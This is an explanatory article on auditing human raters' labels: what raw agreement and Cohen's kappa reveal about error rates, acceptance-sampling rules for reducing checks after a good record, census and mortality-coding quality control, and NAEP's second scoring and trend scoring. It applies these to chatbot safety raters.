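# Sampling audits of human raters' labels, and when high agreement justifies fewer checks

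## What agreement between raters shows and what it leaves out

Developers of AI systems, like schools and census offices, rely on people to label items. An AI company may have raters mark each of a chatbot's answers safe or unsafe, then use the labels to train the chatbot or to report how often it fails. Because raters make mistakes, the company often has a second rater label some or all of the same answers. Suppose two raters have each labelled the same 1,000 answers and agree on 980. Seeing 98% agreement, their manager proposes dropping the second rater to save money.

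A rater is anyone who labels, grades or codes items, also called a scorer, coder, reader or annotator. An audit is a second judgement of a sample of labels, made to estimate or correct the errors in them. Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label, here 98%. Finding out which labels are right requires a reference label, which a checker treats as correct when judging another label. Reference labels mostly come from people too, and can also be wrong. When both raters give an item the same wrong label, this shared error counts as agreement.

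It also matters whether the second rater saw the first label. A check is blind if they did not, and sighted if they saw it and then confirmed or changed it. The two raters in the example worked blind.

### How many errors fit inside 98% agreement

Take labels with two categories, and suppose that each answer has a true label. Either both raters get an answer right, or exactly one gets it wrong, or both do. With only two categories, two wrong labels must be the same label, so the raters disagree on exactly those answers that one of them got wrong. If A is raw agreement, the share of such answers is 1 − A. Write j for the share of answers on which both raters are wrong. Each disagreement contains one error and each shared error contains two, so the raters' error rates e₁ and e₂ add up to

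e₁ + e₂ = (1 − A) + 2j,

and their average, e, is

e = (1 − A)/2 + j.

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, by Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, gives the same equation solved for A. The paper is about computer classifiers, but the counting is the same for human raters.

With A at 98%, the first term is 1%. If the raters share no errors, their average error rate is 1%, or 20 wrong labels among the 2,000 they gave. If they share errors on 10% of the answers, it is 11%, or 220 wrong labels. The manager sees the same 20 disagreements in both cases, and cannot distinguish the cases by studying the two raters' labels more closely.

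With 98% agreement, the raters' average error rate must be at least 1%, and their individual error rates can differ by at most 1 − A, or two percentage points. The manager can safely conclude that the raters are close to interchangeable, but not whether they are good or bad.

### What independence would add

To estimate accuracy from agreement, people commonly assume that raters err independently, meaning that one rater's mistake on an answer makes the other no more likely to be wrong about it. The rate of shared errors is then the product of the two error rates, so if both raters err equally often, j = e². The identity becomes e = 0.01 + e², and its smaller solution is 1.01%. (The larger solution, 98.99%, describes raters who are nearly always wrong, and we can exclude it by assuming that raters do better than chance.) Under independence, 98% agreement therefore means about 1% error, with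 roughly one shared error in 10,000 answers.

Adding a third rater removes the need to assume that all raters err equally often. Platanios and colleagues show that the three pairwise agreement rates determine the three error rates exactly, provided that the errors are independent and each rater is wrong less than half the time.

Unless raters' errors are independent, adding raters does not make it possible to calculate their error rates from agreement alone. A group of N raters has 2^N − 1 unknown error rates, counting the joint ones, but only 2^N − N − 1 agreement rates from which to calculate them. Two raters give one equation for three unknowns, and ten raters leave the calculation ten equations short. Platanios and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent in most practical applications. Their method chooses, among all the error rates that fit the observed agreement, the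 set that makes the errors as nearly independent as possible. On two real data sets, its estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. That is not close enough for the manager, because a few percentage points is more than the whole 1% at issue. The method also favours independence, which is the assumption in doubt.

Raters' errors can coincide just because some items are harder than others, even if the raters never talk to each other and share no prejudice. Suppose that 960 of the 1,000 answers are so easy that neither rater gets them wrong, and that on the other 40 each rater guesses independently with a 50% chance of being right. On average, each rater gets 20 of the 40 wrong, and the two are both right on 10, both wrong on 10, and disagree on 20. Raw agreement is again 98%, but the error rate is 2%, twice what the independence formula gives, and shared errors are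 about a hundred times as common as the formula predicts. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) makes the related algebraic point that judges whose errors are independent within each true class do not in general have independent errors over the whole set.

| 1,000 answers, raw agreement 98% | Both right | One wrong | Both wrong | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
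| No shared errors | 980 | 20 | 0 | 1% |
| Both raters guess on 40 hard answers | 970 | 20 | 10 | 2% |
| Shared errors on 10% of answers | 880 | 20 | 100 | 11% |

With three or more categories, the identity needs another term because two raters can both be wrong and still disagree. If d is the share of items on which they give two different wrong labels, then e = (1 − A + d)/2 + j. Since d cannot exceed 1 − A, the correction is small when agreement is high, at most one percentage point in the example. These items matter more for adjudication, in which a further judgement settles a disputed label, because an adjudicator who only chooses between the two raters' labels may have no correct option.

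### Cohen's kappa

Raters can reach high raw agreement without any skill. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe a task in which 95% of items belong to one category and 5% to the other. Two raters who label at random in those proportions will agree on 90.5% of items (0.95² + 0.05²), so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than chance.

Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

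κ = (A − C)/(1 − C),

where C is the chance agreement. To find C, one multiplies the two raters' rates of use for each label and adds up the products. In a worked example from Artstein and Poesio, two coders sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. One coder calls 30 of them statements and the other calls 40, so C = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and kappa is 0.16/0.46, or about 0.35. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at the level of chance gives 0.

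Because C depends on how often the raters use each label, similar raw agreement can produce very different kappas. In *ChildGaze* (2026), a data set for studying how children work together, two annotators marked 1,418 instances as collaborative or not. They agreed on 93.16%, each used the two labels about equally often, and kappa was 0.86. In *AStockArena* (2026), a test of AI agents that make investment decisions, two sets of annotations agreed on 94.43% of 1,293 records. But one label, "coherent", was used far more than the others, so chance agreement was 0.8908 and kappa was only 0.49. The low kappa reflects a real difference over where "coherent" ends and is not just an artefact of the formula. One annotation set used the label "partially coherent" 15 times and the other 77 times, so at least 62 of the 72 disagreements involved that label.

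Kappa becomes almost useless, however, when the rarer category has very few items. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had AI agents recompute the results of published social-science papers, and had a language model classify the discrepancies behind numbers that did not match. Two annotators then judged whether the model had named the right type of discrepancy in the same 27 cases. One answered "correct" all 27 times, and the other answered "correct" 26 times and "unsure" once, so they agreed on 26 of 27, or 96%. Chance agreement is (27/27) × (26/27) for "correct" plus 0 × (1/27) for "unsure", which is also 26/27, so the numerator of kappa, and therefore kappa itself, is zero.

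Kappa is 0 whenever one rater gives every item the same label and the other does not, because chance agreement then equals raw agreement. *ragR* (2026), which describes a software package for testing AI systems that answer from retrieved documents, reports a kappa of 0 for two annotators who differed on one statement in 30. A single answer can change kappa from 0 to 1. If the first of Kohler's annotators had said "unsure" about the same discrepancy as the second, kappa would have been 1. If neither had said it, kappa would have been undefined (zero divided by zero), as it was for another question about the same 27 cases.

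A kappa of 0 in such a case means that the sample contains almost no evidence on whether the annotators can tell a right classification from a wrong one. It does not show that they were guessing. Kohler and colleagues also report a value of 0.96 for Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement in a way that a dominant label distorts less. AC1 better describes how consistent the two annotators were.

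Neither coefficient detects errors that raters share. Suppose that the two raters of chatbot answers each mark half of the answers unsafe. Chance agreement is then 50% and kappa is 0.96. Kappa is the same whether all 980 matching labels are right or 100 of them are wrong, because the formula uses only the raters' labels and no reference label. Kappa removes the agreement that raters would reach by labelling at random, but raters who misread a guideline in the same way are not labelling at random, so their matching mistakes raise kappa just as matching correct labels do.

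### Reliability and correctness

These coefficients measure what statisticians call reliability, which is how consistently raters apply a scheme. Whether the labels are correct is a separate question, which the literature calls validity. When an item has one right answer, low agreement is evidence of incorrect labels, since two different labels can't both be right. High agreement is much weaker evidence that labels are correct, because two observers may, as Artstein and Poesio put it, "share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong".

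James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a review of agreement measures, that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement. Tight deadlines can too, because they push raters towards superficial judgements. Experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely and repeat one another's biases. Pooling more raters of the same kind cancels only the errors that they do not share.

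A rater's consistency over time has the same limit. Abercrombie and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 crowdworkers label 200 short texts and then label them again two weeks later. The workers repeated their own earlier label 74.2% of the time and matched each other 66.7% of the time. The researchers had picked texts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so ordinary material would probably give higher figures. A manager with only one rater could use repeat labeling to check that rater's consistency, but it would not reveal a rule the rater misunderstood both times.

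### Correcting labels and learning how good they are

People check labels to correct them and to learn how good the labels are overall, including the ones nobody checks. The manager's 98% matters very differently for these two purposes.

The identity gives the exact amount by which a second rater can reduce errors if an adjudicator settles every disagreement correctly. Only the shared errors remain, so the error rate falls from e, the average for one rater working alone, to j. The fall is (1 − A)/2 whatever the value of j. In the example, the second rater lowers the error rate from 1% to zero if the raters share no errors, and from 11% to 10% if they share many. In both cases, the company pays for 1,000 extra labels and gains one percentage point. High agreement is therefore a fair reason to stop using a second rater of the same kind to correct errors, as long as future answers resemble past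 ones and no single error is very serious. A few missed dangerous answers can matter a lot even if they barely change the average error rate.

The second rater was already an inadequate check on the quality of the labels before anyone proposed dropping the position. The manager needs an estimate of j, so someone has to judge a sample of the answers on which the raters agree. This person should have more time, better knowledge or evidence that the raters lacked, and so be likely to get right what the raters get wrong. Checking only the 20 disagreements would not help estimate j.

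A sample can both correct labels and measure agreement. In *Beyond Free-Form Generation* (2026), a study of systems entered in language-processing competitions, one annotator coded all 593 systems and a second independently coded 179 of them. The classifications derived from their codes matched for 163 systems and differed for 16. The second coding could correct errors only among those 16, but it also allows an estimate for the rest. If the sample resembles the 414 systems that only one person coded, a second annotator would have disputed about 37 of them. The researchers computed agreement before they settled the disputes; afterwards it would have been 100%.

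Whether a check should be blind or sighted also depends on its purpose. A sighted check can correct labels well if the checker reads carefully, but it is easy to spoil as a measurement. A checker who confirms every label without reading the item produces 100% agreement, and by the identity all of the first rater's errors are then shared errors. The audit by Kohler and colleagues was only partly blind. The second annotator worked independently of the first, but both saw the language model's classification, so a plausible wrong classification could have persuaded both.

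That audit also shows that high agreement on one question can be a poor reason to skip checks on another. The two annotators agreed on the type of discrepancy in 26 of 27 cases but on its source in only 13, largely because one of them answered "unsure" more often. The results also cannot be generalized to the rest of the collection, because Kohler and colleagues chose four short papers so that annotators could reuse what they learned about each. They warn against using the audit's rates to adjust the figures for the full set.

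## Factory lots and census coding: checking less after a good record

A company that buys screws by the thousand cannot measure each one, so it measures a sample and uses the result to decide whether to accept the delivery. This method, called acceptance sampling, became common during the Second World War, with explicit rules for inspecting less when a supplier has a good record. Statistical offices later applied it to the work of clerks who code census forms and death certificates. The usual calculations assume that the inspector recognizes every defect, but the offices' own studies showed that people who check others' codes can miss half or more of the errors.

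### Accepting a lot from a sample

The inspector works on one lot at a time. A lot is a collection of items of one type, made under essentially the same conditions at about the same time. The sampling plan sets a sample size, n, and an acceptance number, c. The inspector draws n items from the lot at random and classifies each as defective or not. If c or fewer are defective, the buyer accepts the whole lot, including the items nobody examined. Otherwise, the buyer rejects the lot and may return it or have every item checked.

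With labels, the lot is a batch of labelled items and a defect is a wrong label. If a share p of the labels in a large batch are wrong, the batch passes when the sample contains at most c of them:

P(accept) = the sum, for k = 0 to c, of (n choose k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

When the acceptance number is zero, the probability of accepting a batch simplifies to (1 − p)^n. Suppose an auditor checks 60 labels from each batch and accepts the batch only if all 60 are right. A batch with 1% errors passes about 55% of the time (0.99^60), and a batch with 5% errors passes about 5% of the time (0.95^60). A graph of this probability against the true error rate is the plan's operating characteristic curve.

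The table compares this plan with a more lenient one for lots of 400 items, the worked example in Brown and Rutemiller's *A Cost Analysis of Sampling Inspection Under Military Standard 105D*.

| True error rate | Chance of passing: 60 checked, no errors allowed | Chance of passing: 50 checked, up to 2 errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 99% |
| 1.5% | 40% | 96% |
| 2% | 30% | 92% |
| 5% | 5% | 54% |
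| 10% | 0.2% | 11% |

The strict plan rejects nearly half of the batches that have only 1% errors. The lenient plan rarely rejects those batches, but it accepts more than half of the batches with 5% errors. Changing the acceptance number makes one kind of mistake rarer and the other more common. To make both rarer, the auditor has to check more labels.

Buyers usually choose a plan by naming an acceptable quality limit, or AQL. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the last edition of a standard known as MIL-STD-105, defines the AQL as the highest average defect rate that is still satisfactory over a continuing series of lots. In Brown and Rutemiller's example, the AQL is 1.5%, and a supplier with exactly that defect rate has 96% of its lots accepted. The AQL does not guarantee the quality of each accepted lot, because a lot with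 5% defects, more than three times the limit, still has a 54% chance of passing.

Rejecting batches can also improve the labels the buyer receives, if someone checks every label in each rejected batch and corrects the errors. When batches arrive with 5% errors, only one in twenty passes the strict plan uncorrected, so the average error rate falls to about 0.2%. The average after correction is highest, at about 0.6%, when batches arrive with about 1.6% errors, because many of them pass. These figures assume the second check is perfect.

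### What a clean audit proves

The formula for the strict plan also shows how much an auditor can conclude from finding no errors. A high error rate would have made a clean sample unlikely. The highest rate at which a clean sample still has a 5% chance is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. Any error rate above this bound would produce a sample with no errors less than 5% of the time, and in that sense the auditor has 95% confidence that the true rate is lower.

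Sixty clean checks therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 5%, which is a weak claim for labels that are supposed to be 99% right. To claim a rate under 1%, the auditor needs 299 clean checks, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is below 0.05. To claim a rate under 0.1%, the auditor needs 2,995. Batch size hardly matters when the batch is much larger than the sample, so 299 random checks work about as well for a million labels as for 10,000.

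An auditor who finds one wrong label needs about 475 checks in total, planned in advance, to support the same claim that under 1% of labels are wrong. Drawing new samples until one has no errors does not support the claim, because each draw gives a bad batch another chance to pass by luck.

This bound applies to the manager whose two raters agreed on 980 of 1,000 answers. To show that fewer than 1% of those 980 matching labels are wrong, a better-informed checker would have to examine about 250 of them and find no errors. The number is a little below 299 because the sample is a large part of such a small batch, and the 98% agreement does not reduce it further.

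### How a supplier earns reduced inspection

Few buyers could make 299 checks on every lot. MIL-STD-105 makes smaller samples workable by letting the results on recent lots determine how closely the inspector checks the next one. Inspection starts at the normal level and then follows these rules.

| Change | What brings it about |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two rejected lots among five or fewer in a row |
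| Tightened to normal | Five accepted lots in a row |
| Normal to reduced | Ten accepted lots in a row, few defects in their samples taken together, steady production, and a decision that reduced inspection is desirable |
| Reduced to normal | One rejected or borderline lot, irregular or delayed production, or another condition that warrants it |
| Inspection stops | Five rejected lots under tightened inspection, until the supplier corrects the cause |

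Tightened inspection normally keeps the sample size and lowers the acceptance number. Reduced inspection uses a much smaller sample (20 items instead of 50 in the worked example) and adds a borderline zone between acceptance and rejection. The inspector accepts a lot in that zone but returns to normal inspection with the next lot.

To qualify for the smaller sample, a supplier needs ten accepted lots and few defects in the samples taken from them. In the example, those samples contain 500 items in total, of which no more than three may be defective. Three defects in 500 put the true rate below roughly 1.5% with 95% confidence, and 1.5% is the AQL. Brown and Rutemiller calculate that a supplier working exactly at the AQL, with ten lots already accepted, would meet this limit only about 9% of the time. A supplier with a defect rate of 0.3% would qualify at the first attempt about 93% of the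 time. In practice, then, the smaller sample goes to suppliers whose defect rates are well below the AQL.

Once the sample has shrunk to 20, a clean result on its own only puts the defect rate below about 14%. The buyer is relying on the 500 items inspected earlier, which are evidence about today's lot only if the process that made both has not changed. The Department of Defense therefore requires steady production as well as a clean record, and brings back normal inspection when production becomes irregular, even if nobody has found a defect. For an isolated lot, it advises users to consult the operating characteristic curves and pick a plan that gives enough protection without relying on past lots.

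In a labelling project, new guidelines, new raters or a new version of the chatbot can each end steady production. A team that labelled ten batches well under the old guidelines does not yet qualify for a smaller audit sample under the new ones.

The rules also apply to each class of defect separately. A supplier can qualify for fewer checks on scratched paint while remaining under normal inspection for faulty brakes. Similarly, a good record of labeling ordinary answers would not justify fewer checks on the labels of dangerous ones.

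The Department cancelled MIL-STD-105 in 1995, but civilian standards still use its method. Under ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, the American successor, inspectors can switch to reduced inspection after ten lots without a rejection, as the chart in *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* shows. ISO 2859-1, the international standard, replaces the count of ten with a running score that must reach 30, according to *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*. Under both standards, one rejected lot brings back normal inspection.

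### Coders in place of machines

The 1989 standard lists "data or records" among the things it can be used to inspect, and statistical offices had already been using such plans on clerical work for decades. After a census, clerks called coders read written answers, such as a description of someone's job, and give each a number from a long list of categories. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, reviews how the US Census Bureau and the Swedish statistical office checked this work, drawing on papers by the Bureau's statisticians, including Fasteau and Minton.

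The Bureau made the decision about people as well as batches. Beginners might have all their work checked, and coders who did well then had only a sample checked. In 1970 Minton published three rules for deciding whether a coder, typist or keypunch operator was meeting quality standards. An earlier system, which Cook described in 1959, gave coders a point for every error and judged them by their total over a set number of forms.

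For the 1960 census, the Bureau used what it called three-way independent verification. Three people blindly coded the same item, and any code that at least two of them chose became the reference label. In 1970 it saved work by bringing in the third coder only when the first two disagreed, since a third code cannot change the majority when two already match.

The National Center for Health Statistics, which codes the causes listed on American death certificates, combined the three-way check with acceptance sampling. *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding* (Harris and French, 1980) describes the routine. One coder coded a lot of 2,000 to 4,000 certificates, and two others blindly coded a 10% sample of it. If the first coder's error rate in the sample was 5% or less, the lot passed. Otherwise, a fourth person recoded the whole lot.

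A factory inspector can measure a screw, but a coding office has to define the correct code by majority vote or an expert's opinion, and experts disagree with one another and with themselves. Lyberg reports cases in which coders who received the same items twice changed more than 10% of their codes. Some of what an audit counts as error is therefore ambiguity in the item or the guidelines. In a review of wrong industry codes from the Swedish labour force survey, only about 24% of the errors were entirely the coder's fault. Most came from the list of categories or the aids for applying it, and inspecting the coders more closely would not have prevented those.

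Coders' mistakes also tend to come in clusters. This caused a problem when the National Center for Health Statistics tried to save checks through sequential sampling, in which the inspector examines items in the order they were produced and stops as soon as the result is clear. Harris, in *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, estimates that the method could have cut the checking of one batch of hospital records from 500 codes to about 61. But items coded after the stopping point would have had no chance of selection, so the sample could not give an unbiased error rate for the batch. The Center solved that problem by drawing each stage of the sample from across the whole batch, but it still looked for another method because sequential sampling was efficient only with sighted checks.

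### What sighted checkers miss

These offices call a sighted check "dependent verification". Harris summarizes studies at the Census Bureau and the National Center for Health Statistics in which sighted checkers tended to accept the code already in front of them. In some cases they passed as many as 70% of the wrong codes, though they almost never replaced a right code with a wrong one. Because sighted checks miss these errors, they make the labels look much more accurate than they are.

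When the Bureau's results reached Sweden, the statistical office tested the sighted checks from its own 1965 census. Three skilled coders blindly recoded a sample, and their majority code served as the reference label in most cases. For a person's relationship to the head of the household, an easy question, the original coders made 19 errors in 1,147 cases, and 9 remained after the sighted check. For industry, which required a three-digit code, they made 80 errors in 548 cases, and 53 remained. The checkers removed 53% of the errors on the easy question and 34% on the hard one. Lyberg cautions that these figures may exaggerate the checkers' failures, since some of the supposed errors matched a code chosen by one of the three skilled coders. As a rule of thumb, the Swedish office often assumes that a sighted check misses half of the errors.

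Harris likewise reports that sighted checks work better for plain facts such as age or place of birth than for medical causes, which require judgement. Unfortunately, labels that depend on judgement most need checking. For contract raters who use AI tools, a question is whether a first label from the tool sways a human checker in the same way.

If sighted checkers catch about half of the errors regardless of their skill, an office should assign its best people to coding rather than checking. Lyberg gives the example of two equally large groups of coders, with error rates of 10% and 20%. In the usual arrangement, the weaker group codes and the stronger group checks, and 10% of the final codes are wrong. Reversing the roles lowers this to 5%. Swedish planners proposed the reversal for two censuses, but managers resisted it.

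Harris and French made the closest comparison of the methods. They had 30 lots of death certificates checked again in several ways, and each method produced a separate estimate of the original coders' error rate.

| Method | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| Blind expert, corrected for the expert's own errors | 4.27% |
| Majority of three blind coders | 3.75% |
| Sighted checker | 3.67% |
| Expert who saw two earlier codes | 3.05% |

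The first figure is the study's best measure of the truth, and all the others are lower. The sighted checkers' estimate is surprisingly close to that of the three blind coders, but Harris and French doubt that it would be in everyday work. These checkers knew that they were in a special study and that someone would review their decisions, which almost nobody had done in earlier years. They also had to count every change they made as an error, while earlier checkers could change an ambiguous code without recording an error against the coder. The lowest estimate came from an expert who had seen two other people's codes, so skill alone did not prevent an underestimate.

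Blind checks can still miss shared errors. Lyberg repeats an example from medical coding in which the instructions assign code 111 to a certain diagnosis, but a later instruction changes this to 123 if a second diagnosis is present. Two coders who stop reading too early both enter 111 and outvote the careful coder who enters 123, so the system records an error against the careful coder. American health officials tested and rejected the hypothesis that poor coders generally harmed good coders' records in this way. Lyberg still expects individual cases to occur, particularly while new instructions are coming out.

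Two sets of figures suggest how often coders shared the same error. In tests of occupation coding that Lyberg cites, an expert judged the majority code wrong in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. Harris reports that death certificate codes were right 98.5% of the time when all three coders chose them, and slightly less than 80% of the time when only two did. Some of the apparent errors among the unanimous codes may have been the expert's, because Harris and French attributed errors on 1.26% of codes to their blind expert. When error rates are this low, an office cannot measure shared errors well without knowing how often its experts are wrong.

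Blind checking costs more and takes longer, and Lyberg notes that supervisors may learn too late that a coder's work is getting worse. Statistics Sweden nevertheless replaced most of its sighted checks with blind ones. The evidence supports that choice for labels that require judgement, but sighted checks may still be good value for correcting simple slips.

### How missed errors change the arithmetic

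The formulas for accepting a batch use the true error rate p, but the auditor can count only the errors that the checker reports. If the checker misses a share m of the wrong labels and wrongly objects to a share f of the right ones, the reported error rate is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

If the checker never objects to a right label but misses half of the wrong ones, a batch with 5% errors looks like a batch with 2.5%. Under the plan that allows no errors in 60 checks, its chance of passing rises from 5% to 22%. The upper bound on the error rate after a clean audit doubles, so 299 clean checks support a claim of under 2% errors instead of under 1%. Supporting the 1% claim takes 598 clean checks, or 998 if the checker misses 70% of the errors.

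The effect is even greater in one of the Center's plans, which accepted a batch if the checker found no more than seven errors in a sample of 90 codes. Harris shows that a batch with 14% errors would pass about 5% of the time if the checker caught every error, and 71% of the time if the checker missed half of them. Careless checking thus helps a poor coder qualify for fewer checks.

False objections, by contrast, make a batch look worse than it is. If a checker wrongly objects to 1% of right labels, a perfect batch fails the 60-label plan 45% of the time. An auditor can avoid this by having someone adjudicate each objection before counting it as an error. To estimate m, the auditor needs items whose errors are already known. Lyberg describes a similar "master set" of items with established codes, which an office can use to train coders and to see whether a coder's work is deteriorating. Giving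 checkers some items with deliberately wrong labels would measure how often they miss errors.

### A cut in checking after years of good work

In 1982 the National Center for Health Statistics reduced its checks on medical coders, as the manager proposes to do with raters. It needed to save staff, and the coders had a long record of good work, with average error rates between 2.8% and 3.0% from 1980 to 1982. The Center replaced the three-way blind check with a two-way one, in which an adjudicator settled disagreements, and also made the samples much smaller. For death certificates, the sample fell from 900 codes, with up to 45 errors allowed, to 90 codes, with up to seven allowed. Harris reports that the changes cut the staff time spent measuring quality in the three medical coding operations by 75%.

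Dropping the third coder lost little, because more than 90% of items had produced three matching codes, and two coders would have matched on those items as well. The smaller sample had a more serious drawback, which appears only if the coders get worse.

| True error rate | Chance of passing: 900 codes, up to 45 errors | Chance of passing: 90 codes, up to 7 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 94% | 97% |
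| 6% | 11% | 83% |
| 10% | Almost none | 30% |

At the coders' usual 3% error rate, both plans accept nearly every batch, so the Center lost almost nothing by checking less while that rate held. If errors doubled to 6%, the old plan would reject about nine batches in ten and the new plan about one in six. Under the new plan, an average of about six batches would go by before the first rejection, or roughly 15,000 to 18,000 death certificates at the Center's usual batch size. Harris accepts this risk for occasional bad batches but acknowledges that the smaller sample takes longer to reveal a lasting decline.

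Under the factory rule, one rejected lot restores normal inspection. Adopting that rule would have helped less than it seems, because the rejection has to come from the small sample, and at a 6% error rate it usually doesn't. A manager who plans to cut checks after a good record should first decide how large a decline in accuracy would matter, then calculate how many batches would go by before the smaller sample revealed it.

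People may also work differently when they expect fewer checks. Lyberg believes that simply having a control programme improves everyone's work. He offers no experiment to prove it, but the sighted checkers on the death certificates did unusually well when they knew someone would review their work. If he is right, coders' good record under frequent checks is partly due to the checking, and may not last after the checks are cut.

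## School tests: second scoring of a sample and rescoring of old answers

The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs the main national test in American schools, sets the number of scoring checks in advance and does not reduce it when scorers do well. The test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), uses samples of students to measure how groups perform in mathematics, reading and other subjects, and how their performance changes over the years. Computers score most of the multiple-choice questions, and people score the answers that students write themselves. In 2022, 128 people scored about 2.1 million written answers in mathematics, an average of 16,000 each.

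Scorers usually work in teams of 10 to 12 and score one question at a time. They train on the question's scoring guide, and for the more complex questions they must also pass a test on answers with known scores. The computer then shows them one answer at a time, with nothing else the student wrote.

### How many answers NAEP scores twice

While a team works on a question, the computer picks some answers at random and sends them to a second scorer. NCES's *Mathematics Interrater Agreement* gives the share as 5% for large samples and 25% for smaller ones. The numbers of answers scored twice differ much less than the percentages do, since 5% of 20,000 is 1,000 and 25% of 2,000 is 500.

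The number matters more than the percentage. If the scorers agree on a share A of n double-scored answers, the standard error of that agreement rate is

√(A(1 − A)/n).

This is the typical gap between the agreement in the sample and the agreement the team would reach if it scored every answer twice.

| Answers to the question | Share scored twice | Number scored twice | Standard error at 95% agreement |
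|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 0.7 points |
| 2,000 | 25% | 500 | 1.0 points |
| 2,000 | 5% (not NAEP's rule) | 100 | 2.2 points |

With 5% in both cases, the smaller sample would give a much less precise estimate. The formula slightly overstates the error when the second scorers see a large share of the answers. Correcting for this lowers the 1.0 to about 0.8.

Unlike a factory's switching rules, NAEP's second-scoring percentages don't depend on past results. The formula would allow fewer second scores when agreement is high. At 99% agreement, 200 answers give about the same standard error, 0.7 percentage points, as 1,000 answers at 95%. But NCES would have to know in advance that agreement would be 99%. It also uses the second scores to monitor individual scorers, and 200 answers spread across a whole team would provide little information about each one.

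In a project to rate the creative quality of students' answers, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had two judges code at least 100 answers in each national sample, or all of them if there were fewer. The judges then reviewed their agreement and recalibrated where necessary. A sample of 100 can reveal a serious misunderstanding, but an agreement rate of 80% would have a standard error of 4 percentage points.

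### Finding a weak scorer

NAEP supervisors can display the double-scored answers in a table, with first scores in the rows and second scores in the columns, so that exact agreements lie on the diagonal. They can also compare one scorer's scores with everyone else's. Senior staff review the agreement reports every day.

The table for one scorer helps show who is responsible for the disagreements. Suppose 11 scorers mark answers right or wrong, one errs on 15% of answers and the others on 2%, and their errors are independent. The weak scorer will match colleagues about 84% of the time, while each of the others will match theirs about 95%. If the team double-scores 1,000 answers, each scorer takes part in about 180 comparisons, which is enough for an 11-point gap to stand out, though a two-point gap could easily be chance. The table also shows whether a scorer is strict or lenient, because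 the disagreements will mostly fall on one side of the diagonal.

The reports are cumulative, which can hide a recent decline in agreement. If a team agrees on 95% of its first 800 double-scored answers and on 85% of the next 200, the cumulative rate falls only to 93%. NAEP staff therefore compare each printed report with earlier ones.

Supervisors also read about 5% of each scorer's output with the scores in view, a check NCES calls backreading. This lets them correct a scorer's misunderstanding quickly, but the census and health offices' experience suggests that backreading would be a poor way to estimate error rates.

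The level of agreement required depends on the question. NCES expects nearly 100% on a simple two-point mathematics question but accepts 60% on a complex six-point writing task. It also wants kappa above 0.7 for questions with two or three score points and above 0.6 for those with four to six. Staff investigate questions that fall short.

### Rescoring answers from earlier years

None of these tables can detect a change that affects the whole team. Suppose a question asks students to give a reason, and over several weeks all the scorers gradually start accepting vaguer reasons. This is drift, a gradual change in how a rater or a whole team applies the same rules. The scorers still agree on 95% of answers, and students seem to have improved.

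NAEP uses trend scoring to detect drift. Current scorers rescore answers from an earlier assessment, and staff compare the new scores with the old ones, which changes in the current team can't affect. For questions with two or three score points, NCES wants the agreement between years to be within 8 percent of the agreement among the earlier scorers. If the earlier scorers agreed on 95% of answers, the current team must match about 87% of the old scores. The limit is 10 percent for questions with four to six score points.

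That limit allows substantial drift. Suppose each team agrees internally on 95% of answers, but the current team gives credit for a kind of answer that the earlier team rejected, and 6% of all answers are of this kind. Agreement between the years falls to about 90%, which is within the limit, but the share of answers marked correct rises by nearly six points without any improvement by students.

The direction of the disagreements would reveal the drift. In a pool of 500 old answers, the two teams would differ on about 52, and the current team would have given the higher score on about 40 of those. Without drift, it would have given the higher score on about half of them. Anyone who rescores old items should therefore compare the average scores as well as the agreement rate.

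Trend scoring tests whether current scorers agree with past scores, which may be wrong. If the earlier team misread the guide, the current team has to misread it in the same way to pass. This is a reasonable compromise for a test that reports change over time, because a constant error distorts the trend less than a correction made halfway through. Someone who needs students' true level in a single year would need more accurate reference labels than the old scores.

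The method also requires the test and its scoring procedures to stay the same. NCES has no agreement figures between years for the 2008 arts assessment, because its scoring procedures had changed, or for the 2011 writing assessment, which students took on computers for the first time.

The manager of the chatbot raters could use trend scoring when comparing two versions of the chatbot. If raters marked 3% of last year's answers unsafe and 2% of this year's, either the chatbot has improved or the raters have become more lenient. Mixing several hundred of last year's answers, without their labels, into this year's work would help show which is true. Because unsafe answers are rare, these old answers should include many that raters originally marked unsafe, along with some that they marked safe.

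### Comparing scorers in different countries

Leniency shared by all of a country's scorers causes the same problem as drift. The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) compares 15-year-olds across countries, and each country's own scorers handle the open-ended questions, which make up about a third of the test. If one country's scorers were all generous, they would agree with one another, but the country's scores would be too high.

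In the 2022 round, at least two people coded some or all of the answers to each question that needed human coding. OECD evaluated the coders' reliability within and across countries. For the 2012 round, OECD describes an international coder review separate from its analysis of agreement within countries.

Scorers in different countries can be compared directly only if they score the same answers, which is difficult when they work in different languages. PIRLS, an international reading test for fourth-graders, uses a common set of 200 answers in English. This limits the comparison to scorers who read English well, and it does not test how they score answers in their own language. In 2021, agreement between countries on one PIRLS question was only about 0.77, where 1 would be perfect.

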